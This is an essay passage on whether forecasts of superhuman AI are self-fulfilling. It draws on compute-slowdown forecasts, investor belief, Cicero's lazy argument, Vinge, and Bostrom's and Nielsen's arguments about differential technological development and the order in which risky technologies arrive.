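We can find out whether a forecast is self-fulfilling by seeing what happens when people stop believing it. If money and talent left AI and progress collapsed, belief in the forecast had been sustaining that progress, but if somebody still built superhuman intelligence about as soon, the forecast was an ordinary prediction.

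Nobody has run that experiment on today's AI, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated part of the answer in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured AI by the length of the software tasks it can do, based on how long those tasks take people. In their model, if the computing power devoted to AI research grows half as fast, so does the length of those tasks. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delays could be shorter, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development without more computing power.

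The dates therefore seem to depend heavily on investors' confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if today's investments do not earn enough, companies may cut spending sharply, which could limit progress.

Whether superhuman intelligence eventually arrives depends much less on people's confidence that it will. Suppose the chance of its arriving is 5 per cent a year while people believe in it, and would be 0.5 per cent a year if they stopped.

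| Period | Chance of arrival with the belief | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 64% | 10% |
| 100 years | 99% | 39% |
| 500 years | Almost 100% | 92% |

With these figures, the belief would be the main reason a forecast of arrival within twenty years came true, but it would contribute very little to the success of a forecast for the next five centuries. This holds only if some steady research would continue without the belief. If disbelief ended research altogether, even the forecast without a date would be self-fulfilling.

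Revenue is another clue to how much AI development depends on belief. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) distinguishes the productivity that investors expect of AI from the productivity it delivers. While companies build data centres on expectations, their investment depends largely on belief. Once AI reliably earns more than it costs, companies have a reason to keep improving it even if they think superhuman intelligence will never be built.

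Recent forecasts offer some evidence against O'Sullivan, who says that the predicted date of human-level AI has kept slipping since the middle of the last century. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date that AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Prediction markets and models based on computing power moved in the same direction. However, the forecasters and the companies share friends and incentives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

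### The lazy argument

Altman concluded from the inevitability of AI that he should act. Other people conclude that there is no point in doing anything, which is an old mistake. Cicero, in *On Fate*, sets out what ancient philosophers called the idle or lazy argument:

1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
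3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He said some outcomes cannot happen without the actions that lead to them. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Likewise, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result.

Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, argued that if earlier causes settle everything, then nothing is in our power, not even calling the doctor. This is a serious objection to fate, but it doesn't make the lazy argument valid, because "you will recover" does not imply "you would recover whatever you did".

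Superhuman intelligence resembles Milo's wrestling match, which could not take place without an opponent even if it was fated. Superhuman machines cannot arrive unless people build them, so if their arrival is certain, that is partly because people will pay for them, design them and choose not to stop. Even if it will happen, it doesn't follow that nothing we do matters, because our actions are part of what makes it happen.

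Route-independence gives the lazy argument a little more force than it had in Cicero. A patient with six good doctors on call will recover even if one of them stays at home. Similarly, an engineer who resigns from an AI company may make no difference to whether superhuman AI ever exists. But it would be absurd for all six doctors to stay at home for this reason. Even if the patient needs only one, they may care a great deal which one comes and how soon.

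People who want to build AI sometimes argue that a government would achieve nothing by holding back, because somebody else will build the machine anyway. By the same reasoning, a company would achieve nothing by building it. Altman avoided this conclusion because he cared who built it first. But if that matters, governments have a reason to care about it too.

### What stays open

Even if superhuman intelligence were certain to arrive, that would not settle which route comes first, how soon it succeeds, who controls the result or how safe it is. Vinge recognised this immediately after calling the Singularity inevitable, writing, "And yet: we are the initiators." He noted that small things trigger even the largest avalanche and that people have the "freedom to establish initial conditions", although he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

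Vinge's own argument makes that freedom doubtful. He expected that any rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also says that building human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. If competition is powerful enough to guarantee that the machines arrive, it may also be powerful enough to determine what they are like. Both of Vinge's claims can hold only if competition is irresistible over decades but leaves people some choice along the way. That is possible, and Allan Dafoe thought roughly the same about technology in general.

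Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). He proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. He later compared research to pouring sand into a box, where people can choose which corner fills first.

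Bostrom's own example was the order of superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, which might produce tiny robots that copy themselves and spread through the natural world. He thought superintelligence would help people build defences against such robots, while the robots would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose both technologies will arrive, and superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster whenever it comes. Suppose also that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance if it comes first, but only 2 per cent if superintelligence already exists. The chance of getting through both safely is then 72 per cent if nanotechnology comes first (0.9 × 0.8) and 78 per cent if superintelligence does (0.8 × 0.98).

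The choice of route could reverse the recommendation. Bostrom allowed an exception if it was important to reach superintelligence through brain emulation instead of AI, because nanotechnology would make emulation much easier.

Nielsen objects that it is often unclear which technologies protect us. A superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If it raised the risk from nanotechnology to 20 per cent, developing superintelligence first would lower the chance of safety to 64 per cent, and Bostrom's order would be wrong. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, because they might help humans keep up with machines. He has heard others call them obviously offensive, because governments or companies might use them to control people.

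The objection is weaker for technologies whose effects are already visible. Nielsen accepts, for example, that better aircraft safety engineering clearly reduces risk. Reliable ways of controlling a superhuman machine seem to belong in the same category, and it would surely be better to have them before the machine is built. But they would work just as well for a dictator, so developing them first is only clearly safer if people also settle who will give the machine its instructions.
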